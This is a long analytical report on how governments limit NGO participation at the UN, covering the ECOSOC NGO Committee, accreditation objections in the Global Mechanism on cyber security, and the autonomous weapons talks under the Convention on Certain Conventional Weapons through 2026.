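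Some of the Committee's questions are reasonable, such as whether an applicant legally exists. In January 2026 the Committee had just recommended status for a Philippine group, Transnational Anti-Organized Crime Intelligence Group Inc., when the Philippines said that the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked. The Committee then put a question to the group, which deferred its application for the ninth year in a row. But the group had been waiting since 2018, and eight years of deferrals had evidently not settled whether it was suitable.

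Waiting also costs applicants money, because they can speak to the Committee directly only in New York, during a question-and-answer period at the end of some meetings. On 5 February 2026 the Committee adjourned early without holding the period, so groups that had travelled for it lost their chance to speak. In 2025 India had proposed cutting these periods from five to three per session and admitting only organisations that had already answered the Committee's questions in writing.

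### What the approval rates show

The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that monitors the Committee in person, publishes counts for each session. The table draws on ISHR's *Crucial questions on civil society engagement still open* (2025), *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026) and *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026).

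| Session | New applications approved | Deferred applications approved | Who held applications up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed session, 2025 | About 56% of 258 | 7% of 356 | United States, nearly half of deferrals; China, almost a third |
| Regular session, early 2026 | 148 of 237 (62%) | 66 of 381 (17%) | China, India and Pakistan, nearly half of all questions |
| Resumed session, 2026 | 71 of 102 (70%) | 19 of 361 (5%) | China, India and Pakistan, over half of all questions |

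At its resumed 2026 session, the Committee considered 463 applications and approved 90. The "record low" approval rate of 5% reported by ISHR covers only applications carried over from earlier sessions. New applications were approved at a higher rate than at either of the two previous sessions, so an organisation's prospects depend heavily on whether any government questions its application the first time.

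The 5% reflects more than obstruction, because the backlog includes badly prepared applications as well as politically unwelcome ones. The closures at that session are better evidence of obstruction. The Committee closed 49 applications because the organisations had stopped answering its questions, more than double the number of deferred applications it approved. Two of those organisations had applied nearly a decade earlier and had answered questions for over eight years.

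The United States, a democracy, caused more deferrals than China at the resumed 2025 session. The United States asked no questions at the next session, and the approval rate for deferred applications more than doubled. Some of those 66 organisations had probably been waiting because of American questions, though ISHR's figures don't show individual cases. The rate then fell again, perhaps because the easier cases had already been approved.

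The Committee considered 102 new applications at the resumed session, less than half the number at the previous session. A shortage of money may explain the drop. In January the head of the UN office that supports the Committee had warned that its shrinking staff might have to submit fewer applications. An organisation can therefore wait longer before any government looks at its application.

### Withdrawing status

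Organisations can also lose consultative status. On the first day of the January 2026 session, Algeria complained about two organisations that held it. It alleged that Il Cenacolo, based in Italy, was missing from the register of Italian NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the UN Human Rights Council. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group that promotes the African human rights charter, of selling passes to UN premises and speaking on subjects outside its expertise. The Committee asked both organisations for documents, including financial statements.

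Four days later, Algeria called for the Committee to revoke Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French. Switzerland, which is not a member and could not vote, asked for time to have it translated. Costa Rica, Israel and the United Kingdom also wanted to wait, but Israel's motion to adjourn the decision failed.

ISHR recorded 11 votes in favour of Algeria's proposal, including from China, Cuba, India, Pakistan and Türkiye. Chile, Costa Rica, Israel and the United Kingdom voted against, Georgia abstained, and Armenia, Liberia and the United States were absent. The vote produced a recommendation, which ECOSOC was due to consider in June.

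Selling UN passes would be a serious abuse, and Algeria's accusation may have been correct. But members voted before most of them could have read the defence. At the following session, the Committee's outgoing chair, the British diplomat Andrew Sigley, called for reasonable timelines and a transparent review of the evidence in such cases. Algeria responded by asking the Committee to clarify its standards of due process. This was a fair question, but it would have been more useful before the vote.

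Algeria also questioned four other accredited groups, based in Mauritania, Switzerland, Mali and Senegal. It said the same people had appeared at the Human Rights Council under the names of different organisations. If so, the UN has a problem with sham participation that the Committee ought to investigate. But the groups often criticise the same governments that investigate them, so even a justified inquiry will look like retaliation.

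### The Committee from 2027

On 8 April 2026 ECOSOC elected the members for 2027–2030:

- **Africa:** Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa, Sudan and Tunisia
- **Asia-Pacific:** China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- **Eastern Europe:** Estonia and Ukraine
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Cuba, Mexico, Nicaragua and Peru
- **Western Europe and others:** Israel, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States

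Freedom House rates five of the Committee's 19 members "free", six "partly free" and eight "not free", according to Democracy Without Borders' *Repressive states secure most seats on UN’s NGO Committee* (2026). CIVICUS Lens assesses conditions for civil society, which are more relevant to the Committee's work, and classes them as "closed" or "repressed" in 13 of the 19. Pakistan, China and India asked the most questions in 2026. Pakistan is leaving the Committee, but China and India are staying.

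Only 20 countries stood for the 19 seats. In four of the five regional groups, governments agreed in advance to put forward exactly as many candidates as there were seats. The exception was Eastern Europe, where Estonia (44 votes) and Ukraine (38) beat Belarus (23). Russia had lost a similar contest in 2022. Democracies could have forced more such contests by standing, but even the Western group, which includes many democracies, put forward no more candidates than it had seats.

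In an interview with CIVICUS Lens, Maithili Pai of ISHR suggests letting applicants take part online and limiting members' questions to the grounds in ECOSOC's 1996 rules. She would also give UN staff a larger role in assessing applications and, in the longer term, perhaps let them or independent experts make the decisions. But meaningful reform needs the agreement of the Committee's members, and those who use questions to delay applications have little reason to agree.

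### The Global Mechanism's accreditation rule

The Global Mechanism replaced a series of temporary UN groups on cyber security. The last of these, the Open-Ended Working Group, finished in July 2025. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. States take all decisions by consensus.

Organisations that want to attend the plenary and the review conference need accreditation under rules that the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has published. In 2026 they could apply between 7 and 30 April. UN staff sent every application to all member states and treated it as approved unless a state objected in writing by midday on 20 May.

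A state that objects must tell the Chair, but it gives its reasons only "on a voluntary basis", and any reasons it gives can be general. The Chair passes on what she receives to all the other states. She then has up to three months to talk to the objecting governments, after which she reports to the plenary and states can exchange views.

The Chair may ask the plenary to admit an organisation despite an objection, but this requires consensus, so the objecting state can still block the admission. An admitted organisation keeps its place for the rest of the five-year cycle. A rejected organisation can presumably try again the next year, but the same state can object again.

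While states were negotiating these rules, Canada and Chile proposed a majority vote as a last resort, and 41 states backed them, according to interface's *Position Statement*. Under that rule, Russia would have had to persuade other governments that an organisation was unsuitable. States left the proposal out of the agreed text, which itself needed consensus.

interface, a European think tank, had also asked for mandatory, specific reasons and for public notice of who had objected to whom, perhaps in a letter on the forum's website. The reasons stayed voluntary. But on 1 June 2026 López sent states a letter with all the information she had received about objections, and posted it on the website. This matches interface's request closely, though not closely enough to credit the think tank, since several governments wanted more transparency too.

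Consultative status may help an organisation here, which would make the NGO Committee's delays more harmful. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*, a guide for civil society, describes a clearer route for organisations with consultative status, and the published rules mention the non-objection procedure only for those without it. In practice the difference may be small. López told the plenary that UN staff had circulated applications from both kinds of organisation, and she described a single deadline for objections.

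### How many organisations were kept out

Joyce Hakmeh and Lea Kaspar's article *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026) puts the number of blocked applicants at 50 of 92, with Russia alone objecting to 43. It came out four days before the first plenary. Hakmeh and Kaspar disclose a stake in the matter, as they are affiliated with Oxford Information Labs and Global Partners Digital, both of which states had blocked.

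Other accounts give different totals.

| Who gave the figure | Blocked | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hakmeh and Kaspar | 50 | 92 |
| The Netherlands, in the plenary | 50 | 92 |
| EU, in the plenary | 50 | 70 |
| EU, in writing | 43 | 70 |
| A youth group, in the plenary | More than 60 | Not stated |

The figure for Russia is the best supported. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows that Canada and the Netherlands both gave it in the opening debate, though the Netherlands did not name Russia. Russia's delegate spoke soon afterwards to answer what he called unjustified attacks and did not dispute the number.

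The total of 43 objections in the written version of EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) is probably Russia's count alone, and the EU's speaker corrected it to 50 when she read the statement out. The figure of 70 is harder to dismiss, because NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that gained accreditation, attributes it to the forum's secretariat. Perhaps 70 organisations applied without consultative status and another 22 already had it. That would also explain why the United Kingdom accused Russia of objecting to more than half of all applicants while Switzerland said almost half, since 43 is 61% of 70 but 47% of 92. No official document cited in the debate confirms this explanation.

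The youth group's figure of more than 60 appears in the UN's transcript of the session for accredited organisations on 22 July. It may count objections rather than organisations, since two states can object to the same group, or it may be wrong. López mentioned eight objecting states when reporting to the plenary but gave no total for organisations. Fifty of 92 is the best-supported figure. The Netherlands could have taken it from Hakmeh and Kaspar's article, but its diplomats had also had López's letter for seven weeks, so they could have checked the figure themselves.

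By any of these totals, states kept out a large share of applicants. The 92 included universities, companies and technical bodies as well as civil society groups. The United Kingdom said that six of the organisations Russia blocked had previously held accreditation in the Open-Ended Working Group. Canada later said that organisations from Mexico, Brazil, Peru, Panama, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa were missing.

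Russia's objections did not keep out every critic of governments. Access Now, which campaigns against internet shutdowns, used its four minutes to criticise commercial spyware and state-sponsored harassment of journalists. The Association for Progressive Communications raised the surveillance of women and human rights defenders. InternetLab, a Brazilian think tank, complained about the objections themselves.

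### The reasons for objecting

Russia gave its reasons in the plenary after eight other speakers had raised the objections. Under the agreed rules, organisations must contribute objectively and avoid "politicizing issues". Russia's delegate said every organisation his country had refused had failed this standard, either by blaming states for computer attacks without evidence or by spreading propaganda to damage countries' reputations.

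Poland found this hard to reconcile with the work of one organisation Russia had blocked, a research centre on the international law of cyberspace at the University of Łódź. The centre has worked on UN cyber policy for years through submissions, statements and side events. Two Estonian organisations were also on the list, and Estonia objected to the standard itself. Its delegate argued that criticism of a state is a normal part of diplomacy and that a government can rebut it without excluding the critic.

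Estonia had the stronger argument. Much of cyber security researchers' work is identifying who carried out an attack, and sometimes it was a government. If attribution counts as politics, a state can use the rule to exclude the people most likely to have evidence against it. Russia might have made a stronger case by showing that a particular organisation had made a false accusation, but it gave a single explanation for all 43 organisations.

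Other governments also used the rule, and Russia complained that some had blocked Russian NGOs without telling it why. Estonia had objected on the EU's behalf to one Russian applicant, the cyber security company Positive Technologies, and published the reasons: the company's group works for Russia's security service, the FSB, and has been under EU sanctions since 2023.

The EU objected to one applicant instead of 43, and gave a reason that others can check. But it used the same power to exclude an organisation that other states might have wanted to hear. Its argument is also hard to reconcile with its call for openness, because Russia could use the same argument to object to any Western company with intelligence agencies among its customers. Publishing reasons makes objections easier to challenge, but states can still object on grounds that their opponents will reject.

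Governments that defended the objections also made a more general argument about sovereignty. Nicaragua said that states had agreed the procedure by consensus and that nobody could now reinterpret their right to object. China's delegate said that his government supported NGO participation in principle, provided that NGOs followed the agreed procedure. He added at the second plenary meeting that governments that wanted to hear from NGOs could meet them in another room. He argued that the forum's conclusions would matter only if every country could accept them, so every country had to be comfortable with the process.

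Nicaragua is right about the wording of the rules, which encourage states to use objections "judiciously" but do not oblige them to. Kiribati gave the most persuasive reply. Its delegate said that Kiribati did not question the right to object, but that an objection "was meant to open a conversation, not to quietly close a door". The delegate pointed out that the same rules provide for consultations after an objection, and that these can achieve little if the objecting state won't say what is wrong.

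Kiribati and New Zealand also argued that small countries lose the most. A large government can consult experts at its own companies and universities, while a delegation from a remote island state may meet such experts only at the UN. Accredited organisations have no vote and cannot prevent any government from deciding as it likes, which weakens the sovereignty argument. An objection limits what 192 other states can hear in the room more than it protects the objecting state's freedom to decide.

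The two sides did not divide strictly by type of government. Oman, an absolute monarchy, argued for involving the private sector, academia and other parties with experience, because governments don't always have the information needed to counter cyber threats. It may have been thinking more of companies than of rights groups. Still, a group looking for allies could find some among authoritarian delegations.

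### Groups that agree with their governments

Accreditation does not prove that an organisation is independent. The National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS) learned on 1 June that its application had succeeded. At an online meeting on 17 July, its representative said the forum's most important task was to move towards new binding legal obligations. Russia's delegation pressed for binding agreements at the plenary the following week.

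NAIIS, itself an accredited NGO, also took its government's side on access. López wants NGOs to be able to take part in the forum's thematic groups as well as its informal meetings. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) calls this position "debatable" and notes that not all states support it. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations, a state university that trains diplomats, likewise told the plenary that it preferred binding agreements to voluntary norms.

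A government-organised NGO would probably take these positions, but so would a sincere supporter of the Russian view. Many Western organisations agreed with their own governments that Russia had objected too often, and that alone does not show that they are state-run. The accreditation rule does little to help distinguish government-organised NGOs from sincere supporters, since it requires applicants to describe their purpose, programmes and activities but does not mention funding.

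A strict non-objection rule can still give such groups more weight. When Russia blocks 43 organisations and a few that share its views get in, those few make up a larger share of the civil society groups that delegates hear from. Western governments can counter this by objecting to Russian applicants, as the EU did, but this leaves fewer groups in the forum overall.

### What blocked groups could still do

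López had asked the eight objecting states for their reasons, suggested alternatives and invited them to talk to the organisations directly, but none had changed its position when the plenary opened. She told the plenary on 20 July that it had "not been possible to facilitate additional accreditations", though she would keep trying. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), an analysis written after the session, also found that the consultations had not changed the objecting states' positions.

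Blocked organisations could still send written contributions for the forum's website, organise events around the session and join the informal meetings that the Chair holds with all interested groups. According to the Global Partners Digital guide, only accredited organisations can submit written contributions, but the UN's published rules don't include this limit. More than 130 representatives of states, UN bodies and NGOs attended the online meeting on 17 July. Hakmeh and Kaspar also suggest that friendly governments include independent experts in their delegations, where another state's objection would not apply.

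Others sometimes spoke for the blocked groups. One of them, interface, was absent because of an objection, but Germany drew the plenary's attention to its study of how states carry out measures to build trust with each other. The Kenya ICT Action Network, Access Now and InternetLab all said their statements reflected consultations with a wider group of organisations. But those who spoke chose what to pass on, and a blocked group could not answer a delegate's question in the room.

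The blocked groups' campaign against the objections visibly affected the debate. On 17 July more than 30 organisations and experts signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which asked governments to raise the matter at the first plenary and to insist that objections did not extend to the thematic groups. Three days later, many governments did both. Canada, Switzerland and Australia expressed support for the statement, and Portugal said it subscribed fully to the recommendations.

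Some of these governments would have complained anyway, as Hakmeh and Kaspar predicted. The statement probably helped them make the same points. The criticism prompted Russia to explain itself in public, but it did not get any organisations into the plenary.

### The dispute over the thematic groups

The most important remaining opportunity for civil society is the two thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One will discuss specific threats to cyber security, and the other will discuss how to help countries that lack the skills or money to deal with them. Both are supposed to draft recommendations for the plenary, so an organisation that took part could comment while states were still working on a text.

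Governments disagree about whether the blocked organisations may attend the thematic groups. Canada, Colombia, the United Kingdom and others say that objections apply only to the plenary and the review conference, because the groups are informal. The United Kingdom cited a precedent from May 2024, when organisations without accreditation joined an informal meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group. Russia says that the only outsiders allowed in are experts invited to give a briefing, that all states must approve each briefing, and that the speakers must come from accredited organisations. Iran and Cuba also want the accreditation rule to cover the groups.

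The text favours Canada's side. The published rules provide for accreditation to "substantive plenary sessions and review conferences" and do not mention the thematic groups. Another passage, quoted in the joint statement, has the groups meeting "with the participation of, inter alia, technical experts and other stakeholders". Russia's reading is hard to reconcile with the words "and other stakeholders".

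China's delegate argued that if the groups follow looser rules than the plenary, states will have less confidence in what they produce, and the groups will turn into a workshop or a side event. New Zealand called the groups' informality "a feature, not a bug", because it allows the detailed discussion that a formal meeting does not.

López appears to agree with New Zealand, and she has already appointed four diplomats, from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, to run the groups. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and four other states also objected to those appointments, because she made them without consensus. She may be able to admit the blocked organisations in December despite similar objections. But the plenary can adopt the groups' recommendations only by consensus, so a government that objects to the organisations' presence can still block the recommendations.

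## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The AI Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty restricting arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties include Russia, China, the United States, Israel and India, and they decide by consensus. NGOs were working on the subject before the talks began in 2013, so the talks are the longest test of what campaigners can achieve in an AI-related negotiation that includes authoritarian governments.

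### How the subject reached the agenda

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. In April 2013 NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. It now has more than 300 member organisations, according to an AFP story republished by HeadTopics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. In November 2013 the convention's parties agreed to discuss the subject, and they held a first informal meeting in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, has led the work since 2017.

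The campaign most likely led governments to discuss autonomous weapons sooner than they otherwise would have, and it made a ban one of the options they had to discuss. The subject reached a UN agenda a year after the NGO report *Losing Humanity*, which is fast for disarmament diplomacy, and the convention's parties had not discussed it before. Governments would probably have taken it up eventually without the campaign. A UN human rights expert had warned about lethal robots in 2010, and the US Department of Defense issued its own policy on autonomous weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, so its officials must have been working on it for some time.

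### "Meaningful human control"

In a paper on UK policy published in April 2013, Article 36, a British NGO in the campaign, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. By the first Geneva meeting, thirteen months later, several governments were using the phrase.

The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves open how much control is enough. An operator who has ten seconds to approve each target that a system proposes has some control, but perhaps not enough time to tell a tank from a bus. Campaigners wanted a standard that would rule out such a system. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, because a government could endorse it without specifying how much time an operator needs.

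The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its 2012 policy. In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons but don't mention meaningful human control. In a 2022 draft, the Chair tried to specify what human involvement the law requires, and mentioned both control and judgement, according to Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most of that draft was dropped. By 2025 the working text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control".

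Governments' adoption of the phrase "meaningful human control" is better evidence of influence than anything the civil society coalitions could show from the AI Dialogue, because the phrase was distinctive and had a known author and an earlier date. But the working text dropped the word "meaningful", which expressed most of the demand. The term "context-appropriate" lets each army argue that its own context requires less control.

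### What NGOs may do in the expert group

NGOs attend the expert group as observers, alongside international organisations and countries that have not joined the convention. They can speak and submit papers, but states don't need their agreement. In *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36* (2022), for example, Moyes thanks states for their written proposals, makes some general points and then asks a question about the proposals.

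A willing Chair can give observers more access. In January 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, held an online consultation with observers and took them through his team's latest changes to the draft (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Organisations could object to specific wording while he was still able to change it. Their role was still consultative, and this access depended on the goodwill of one diplomat.

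In November 2022 Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, called the convention "once a good model" for civil society participation. It blamed the decline on Russia's delegation, which it said had repeatedly kept NGOs out of informal meetings that used to be open.

### Russia's procedural objections in 2022

The expert group's first session of 2022 opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's delegation asked to postpone the meeting, partly because sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. Switzerland replied that it had no restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The argument took up two of the five days. The Chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then made the meeting informal so that states could at least discuss the proposals they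 had brought. The official report (UNODA, 2022) mentions the informal format but not the reason for it.

The informal format had no webcast. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked the Chair to continue webcasting anyway, and he agreed, but Russia blocked it. NGOs could then follow the discussion only if they had someone in Geneva. Ray Acheson, who writes Reaching Critical Will's reports on the talks, had to rely on second-hand accounts of the last three days, as *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* notes (Acheson, 2022).

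In July Russia directly challenged the NGOs' presence. Reaching Critical Will (2022) reported that India backed the attempt. Damico ruled that the NGOs could stay. When he had to release the interpreters and move the meeting to another room on the final evening, Russia argued that the meeting had become informal and the NGOs should leave. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) reports that eleven states spoke up for the NGOs, including the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Pakistan, and Damico stood by his ruling. Pakistan's support is striking because its diplomats are among those who ask the most questions on the UN's NGO Committee. A government may object less to disarmament experts than to groups that report on its own human rights record.

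Acheson is a campaigner, but Boulanin gives a similar account. He found that Russia often raised procedural points, many of them about civil society, and that Cuba and India sometimes echoed them. Most delegations rejected the arguments, and Russia failed to remove the NGOs. But answering the arguments took up much of the time set aside for the proposals and slowed the negotiation.

The NGOs' presence at the talks did not help them save Damico's draft, which set out possible limits on autonomous weapons and the human involvement that the law requires. Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India opposed most of it, and the group could adopt a report only after removing nearly all the substance. The remaining text was a recommendation to "intensify" discussion of the proposals the following year.

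The same thing had happened in 2021. Russia, India and Cuba rejected most of that year's draft, so the Belgian chair issued it as his own summary. Sixteen states then complained, without naming Russia, that someone was abusing the consensus rule.

### The democracies that resisted

Russia's obstruction drew attention away from governments that sought a similar result more politely. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed a set of voluntary principles and good practices. They held that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. They also argued that states should agree on what the rules would be before deciding whether to make them binding, a position the head of the US delegation often summarized as "form should follow function".

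After nine years, this approach was becoming hard to distinguish from delay, though it is a sensible way to begin a negotiation. Acheson pointed out that most of the proposal's sponsors were themselves developing autonomous weapons. New Zealand objected that the proposal would permit systems that select targets without a human operator. Stop Killer Robots argued that a voluntary framework would permit such weapons without setting the limits they needed.

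Several authoritarian governments took positions closer to the campaign's. Kazakhstan co-sponsored a draft treaty protocol in 2022. In a paper submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, Venezuela called for binding rules. China submitted a paper proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, an approach France and Germany also supported that year.

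A government's investment in autonomous weapons seems to predict its position better than its political system does, at least for Russia, the United States, Israel and South Korea. China, which has a large stake in military AI, fits this pattern less well. It has kept its options open with what the French analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, calls "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

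### The votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the General Assembly. In 2023 a group of states led by Austria took the subject there, and the Assembly has returned to it every year since. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn. The full Assembly then votes again, usually in December.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Against in the First Committee |
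|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states, NGOs and others | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's draft, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
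| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163, 5, 9 | Expected in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In 2023 states in the First Committee voted to request a report on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 almost as many voted to request negotiations. The United States voted for the committee's first two resolutions on these weapons and against the next two. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026.

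Fewer countries support a binding treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution, which called for negotiations on "an instrument" that could turn out to be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 pushed for binding rules at the Review Conference in November. The campaign's higher figure probably includes countries that have not joined the convention and so could not take part in its decisions.

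NGOs had easier access to the Assembly's process than to Geneva's. The Secretary-General invited them to submit views for his 2024 report. The 2024 resolution opened the New York consultations, held in May 2025, to civil society, scientists and industry as well as to every UN member. NGOs could therefore address governments that rarely or never attend the Geneva meetings. When the expert group's Chair, in den Bosch, briefed the meeting, he welcomed delegates who were new to the process (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Russia could not block the consultations by refusing to adopt an agenda.

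However, the consultations produced no negotiated text, so access to them gave NGOs no direct influence over any rules. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and none of these four started treaty negotiations in New York. The resolutions only put pressure on the convention's parties.

### The end of the expert group's mandate

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Over successive sessions, In den Bosch built up a draft. The last two sessions were in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. He told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the group had adopted its final report on the last day of the final session, according to a United Nations transcript.

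Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia. But its adoption gave the Review Conference a text to start from. Before the conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. NGOs and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wanted binding rules within a year.

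### The dispute over observers

In the week before the conference, Russia held up two smaller meetings under the convention, on mines and on explosive remnants of war. It refused to accept their agendas unless observers spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under Russia's terms, the slot would end if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

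Russia was targeting the EU, which attends as an observer and had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. But the conditions would also have applied to NGOs. If one group had described a drone strike in Ukraine, every observer could have lost the right to speak. Ireland called the plan "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United Kingdom said that moving observers to the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also objected, even though it opposed the treaty the NGOs had come to ask for.

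Russia raised the same objection when the Review Conference opened on 16 November, and the parties could not adopt an agenda. They spent much of the week in informal talks behind closed doors, so NGOs could not hear most of the bargaining. Human Rights Watch warned delegates that civilians would be "dangerously exposed" if governments did nothing, The Straits Times reported. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of countries that have not joined the convention, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report.

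On Friday night technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, so the delegates squeezed into a smaller room upstairs. At one point fifteen of them negotiated in whispers on a staircase.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed during the week. He wants a treaty, and parts of his account are second-hand, but news reports confirm the outcome and the dispute over the word "negotiate".

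| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
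| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The states that wanted a treaty first gave up on making it binding, to try to win over both Russia and the United States. They then lost the word "negotiate", apparently because of Russia alone. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations, and diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had been looking for a compromise. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that some countries were hiding behind Russia.

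Both accounts can be true. The United States had opposed a binding mandate before the conference and did not need to block one while Russia was doing so. If Russia had dropped its objections, the parties would have had a mandate to negotiate prohibitions, but the United States could still have insisted later that the prohibitions be voluntary.

Other democracies also opposed a binding agreement. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, along with Türkiye, and The News International adds Israel. But the Antena 3 article also says that European and NATO countries, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, which is hard to reconcile with British, French and German opposition. Perhaps these three governments preferred a voluntary text but would have accepted a protocol if everyone else had. In that case, they were reluctant but did not cause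 the failure.

The parties now have two years to produce an instrument. The expert group can recommend whether to make it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said states were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

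The expert group's new mandate goes further than its previous one, which was limited to "elements of an instrument". But any party can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028. Since Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", the campaigners have good reason to expect another refusal.

### Campaigners or sympathetic states?

A sceptic could argue that much of this history would have happened without the NGOs' campaign, because governments such as Austria, Mexico and New Zealand wanted limits on autonomous weapons for their own reasons.

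That doesn't account for the term "meaningful human control", which governments took from an NGO, but it does fit the 2026 conference. The NGOs asked for a one-year deadline, while the seven sympathetic governments sponsoring the proposal put forward two years. About a dozen states backed one year, so the campaigners or the ICRC may have persuaded some delegations, but they did not persuade the governments writing the proposal.

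The move to the General Assembly is harder to judge. Acheson called for negotiations outside the convention in March 2022. That August, Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) criticised Norway, the Netherlands and Germany for still claiming that the convention was the only appropriate forum. A year later the Assembly took up the subject and all three voted in favour, which looks like a success for the NGOs.

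But Norway, the Netherlands and Germany were also among the sixteen states that complained about the abuse of consensus in December 2021. They had seen the talks fail twice and knew this without being told by NGOs. The resolution they supported also left the Geneva talks in place, which suited them better than the separate treaty process that Acheson wanted. The Austrian diplomats who led the resolution could say how much the NGOs' arguments mattered to them, which would be more useful here than another comparison of dates.

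Sceptics also have to explain why so many governments came to support a binding instrument. In March 2022, Stop Killer Robots counted 70 parties to the convention that wanted to negotiate one. In November 2026, it counted 130 countries in favour. The two counts cover different groups of countries, but that alone can't explain so large an increase. Campaigning may have produced some of it, and so may the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where governments could see armies using AI to find targets.

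The campaign most clearly influenced the vocabulary of the talks and plausibly influenced their agenda, but it had much less effect on decisions. After thirteen years, the parties adopted a mandate that Russia and the United States could accept, though most of the other parties had tried to improve it.

### Negotiating somewhere else

Campaigners can cite precedents for leaving a forum where consensus has failed. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly. Shortly before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons. After the conference, the ICRC said that states must find a way to hold the negotiations that 163 of them had called for.

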